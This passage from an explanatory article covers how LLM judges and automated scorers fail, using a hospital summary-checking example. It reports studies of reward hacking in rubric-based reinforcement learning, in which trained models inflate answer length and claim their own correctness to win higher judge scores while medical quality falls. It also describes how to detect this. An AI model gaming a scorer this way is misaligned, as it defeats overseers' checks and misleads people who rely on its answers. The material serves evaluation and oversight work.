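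The remaining errors are also a different mix from the original ones. Suppose 15 of the 100 serious errors were wrong doses, which the scorer can't recognise, and it caught 80 of the other 85. Wrong doses were 15% of serious errors before filtering and are 75% afterwards. A second filter with the same weakness would therefore catch a much smaller share of the remaining errors, even if it also caught 80% of serious errors in unfiltered summaries.

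### Choosing the best-scoring draft

Instead of discarding bad outputs, a company can have its system write several drafts and send out the one with the highest score. This can make missed errors more common. Suppose 1% of drafts have a flaw that the scorer rates above everything else, such as an invented test result that makes a summary look unusually thorough. The flawed draft wins whenever there is at least one among n drafts, which happens with probability

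$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

| Drafts to choose from | Flawed outputs sent out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |

The average score rises as the number of drafts grows, so the company will think its system is improving. A validation on ordinary drafts would give little warning, because only about ten in 1,000 would have the flaw.

This happens only if the scorer gives flawed outputs higher scores. If the flaw doesn't affect the score, selection leaves the flaw rate at 1%, and if the flaw lowers the score, selection makes flawed outputs rarer. The translation metric COMET was a milder case, since it penalised wrong numbers too weakly. To find out which case applies, experts have to examine the selected outputs rather than a sample of all the drafts.

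### Training against a scorer

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times. A language model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and the training program adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In rubric-based training, the judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is usually the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets.

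*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The bias comes from features that raise the score without making the answer better, such as extra length or a claim that the answer is correct. If these features vary little in the validation sample, the score will follow quality closely and correlate well with experts' scores. But training can raise the score by adding these features instead of improving quality, which researchers call reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a 2023 study that found that training against a learned reward model eventually lowers quality as measured by a better reward model.

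Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They checked the results with a panel of three leading models. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and the stronger one on 92%.

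With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the judge had newly credited since the previous check. On medical questions, this rate rose from 39% to 65% over training. Part of this rise might only mean that real improvements had run out, leaving mostly the judge's random mistakes. But the model's HealthBench score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the weak judge's score was highest at or near the end.

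With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% and the HealthBench score kept rising, so a better judge helped a great deal. But when Mahmoud and colleagues asked judges to compare answers without a rubric, the judges preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the criteria mostly rewarded completeness.

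*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger decline. It trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical criteria and then tested it on HealthBench. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria for each question, which resemble those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the training had not used.

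The trained model's answers were four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral to a doctor shouldn't be buried in text. Cutting the answers by 42% left the score on the physicians' criteria about the same, so length wasn't the main cause.

A better explanation is that many easy points can make up for a missing essential one, which is also why averages are unsafe for scoring. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the training reward. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase raised it. Anyone planning to train a model against a scorer can run this test beforehand.

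Keeping the same criteria but giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met recovered a third of the loss. The full method, which also lists failures that cancel a group's credit, reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. On writing and dialogue tasks, however, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model.

These studies are weaker evidence about expert scores than they may appear. The panel in the first study consisted of models. In the second, physicians wrote the criteria, but another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did the scoring. No clinician read the trained models' answers to confirm that they had become worse. The decline is still credible because judges from two model families, shown the medical answers without the criteria, also preferred the untrained model.

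In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model learned to claim in its answers that they were correct, and the judge could give such answers high marks. When an LLM was told to ignore these claims and quote evidence for each content criterion it credited, the average score on regrading fell from 0.83 to 0.42, though stricter grading may account for some of the drop. Late in training, for 41% of the questions, all eight answers got full marks, so the scores no longer separated better answers from worse ones on those questions.

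Developers can watch for reward hacking by regularly scoring the model's answers with a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using a stronger judge from a different model family. If the second judge's scores fall while the training judge's rise, a constant difference in strictness wouldn't explain it. This check misses any flaw that both judges reward, and LLM judges often make the same mistakes, so experts still need to read some of the answers when both scores rise.

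### When to validate again

The hospital validated one scorer, with one set of instructions, on one system's outputs. The parts of the validation that the hospital needs to repeat depend on which of these changes.

| Change | What the hospital needs to do |
|---|---|
| Only the threshold | Recount misses and false alarms from the stored scores |
| Only the prevalence of errors | Recalculate how many flags will be right |
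| The scorer's model, prompt or software | Run the new version on the existing labelled outputs and planted errors |
| The system that writes the summaries | Have experts label a sample of the new system's summaries |
| The task, or what counts as a serious error | Write new criteria, plant new errors and collect new labels |

Testing a change to the scorer takes fairly little work because the expert labels already exist. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that guidance for practitioners already recommends rerunning a changed judge on the same human-labelled data. Mohammadi's study showed that even a software update should be tested this way. But if the hospital has tuned the new prompt on those labelled outputs, it will need newly labelled outputs for the test.

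A change in the system being scored is easier to overlook, since the scorer stays the same. Fiedler tested whether a judge's accuracy carries over from one model's answers to another's, measuring accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. This is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels at random. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, marked exam answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

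On mathematics questions, the judge scored 0.64 on Gemma's answers and 0.67 on Qwen's, so a hospital in a similar position could have reused its validation. On biology questions, it scored 0.18 on Gemma's and 0.53 on Qwen's. In one biology case, Fiedler found that correcting both models' results with one model's error rates made the weaker model appear better, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. A hospital can't know in advance which of these cases it is in, so it needs at least some expert labels for each new system.

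If a developer has trained its system against the hospital's scorer or a similar model, the errors that the scorer misses may be much more common in the new outputs than in the old ones.

### What random expert review can detect

Doctors may start prescribing a new drug, or a supplier may update a model, without anyone announcing it. Experts can look for the effects of such changes by regularly reading a random sample of the summaries that the scorer passed.

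Suppose experts read 100 summaries a week passed by the filter that has 80% sensitivity and a 3% false-alarm rate. At the usual rate of 0.21%, they will find about one serious error every five weeks. The hospital could decide to investigate if they find three or more in four weeks.

| Scorer's sensitivity | Errors expected in 400 passed summaries | Chance of an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as validated | 0.8 | 5% |
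| 40% | 2.5 | 45% |
| 0% | 4.1 | 78% |

A month of review will therefore probably reveal a complete failure, but it will more likely than not miss a halving of sensitivity. The staff who check the flags can often notice a problem sooner. They would normally confirm 80 errors in 10,000 summaries, but only 40 if sensitivity fell to 40%. However, they would also confirm 40 if the summarising system were making half as many errors. Reading the passed summaries helps tell these explanations apart, because missed errors become more common if the scorer has got worse and rarer if the system has got better.

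Running a fixed set of planted errors through the scorer every week needs no expert time and quickly shows whether it still detects the known types. Neither the planted errors nor the scorer's flags can reveal a new type that the scorer has never detected, so the hospital depends on incident reports and random review of summaries the scorer passed. If the new type appears in one passed summary in 1,000, experts have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 100 a week, that takes seven months.
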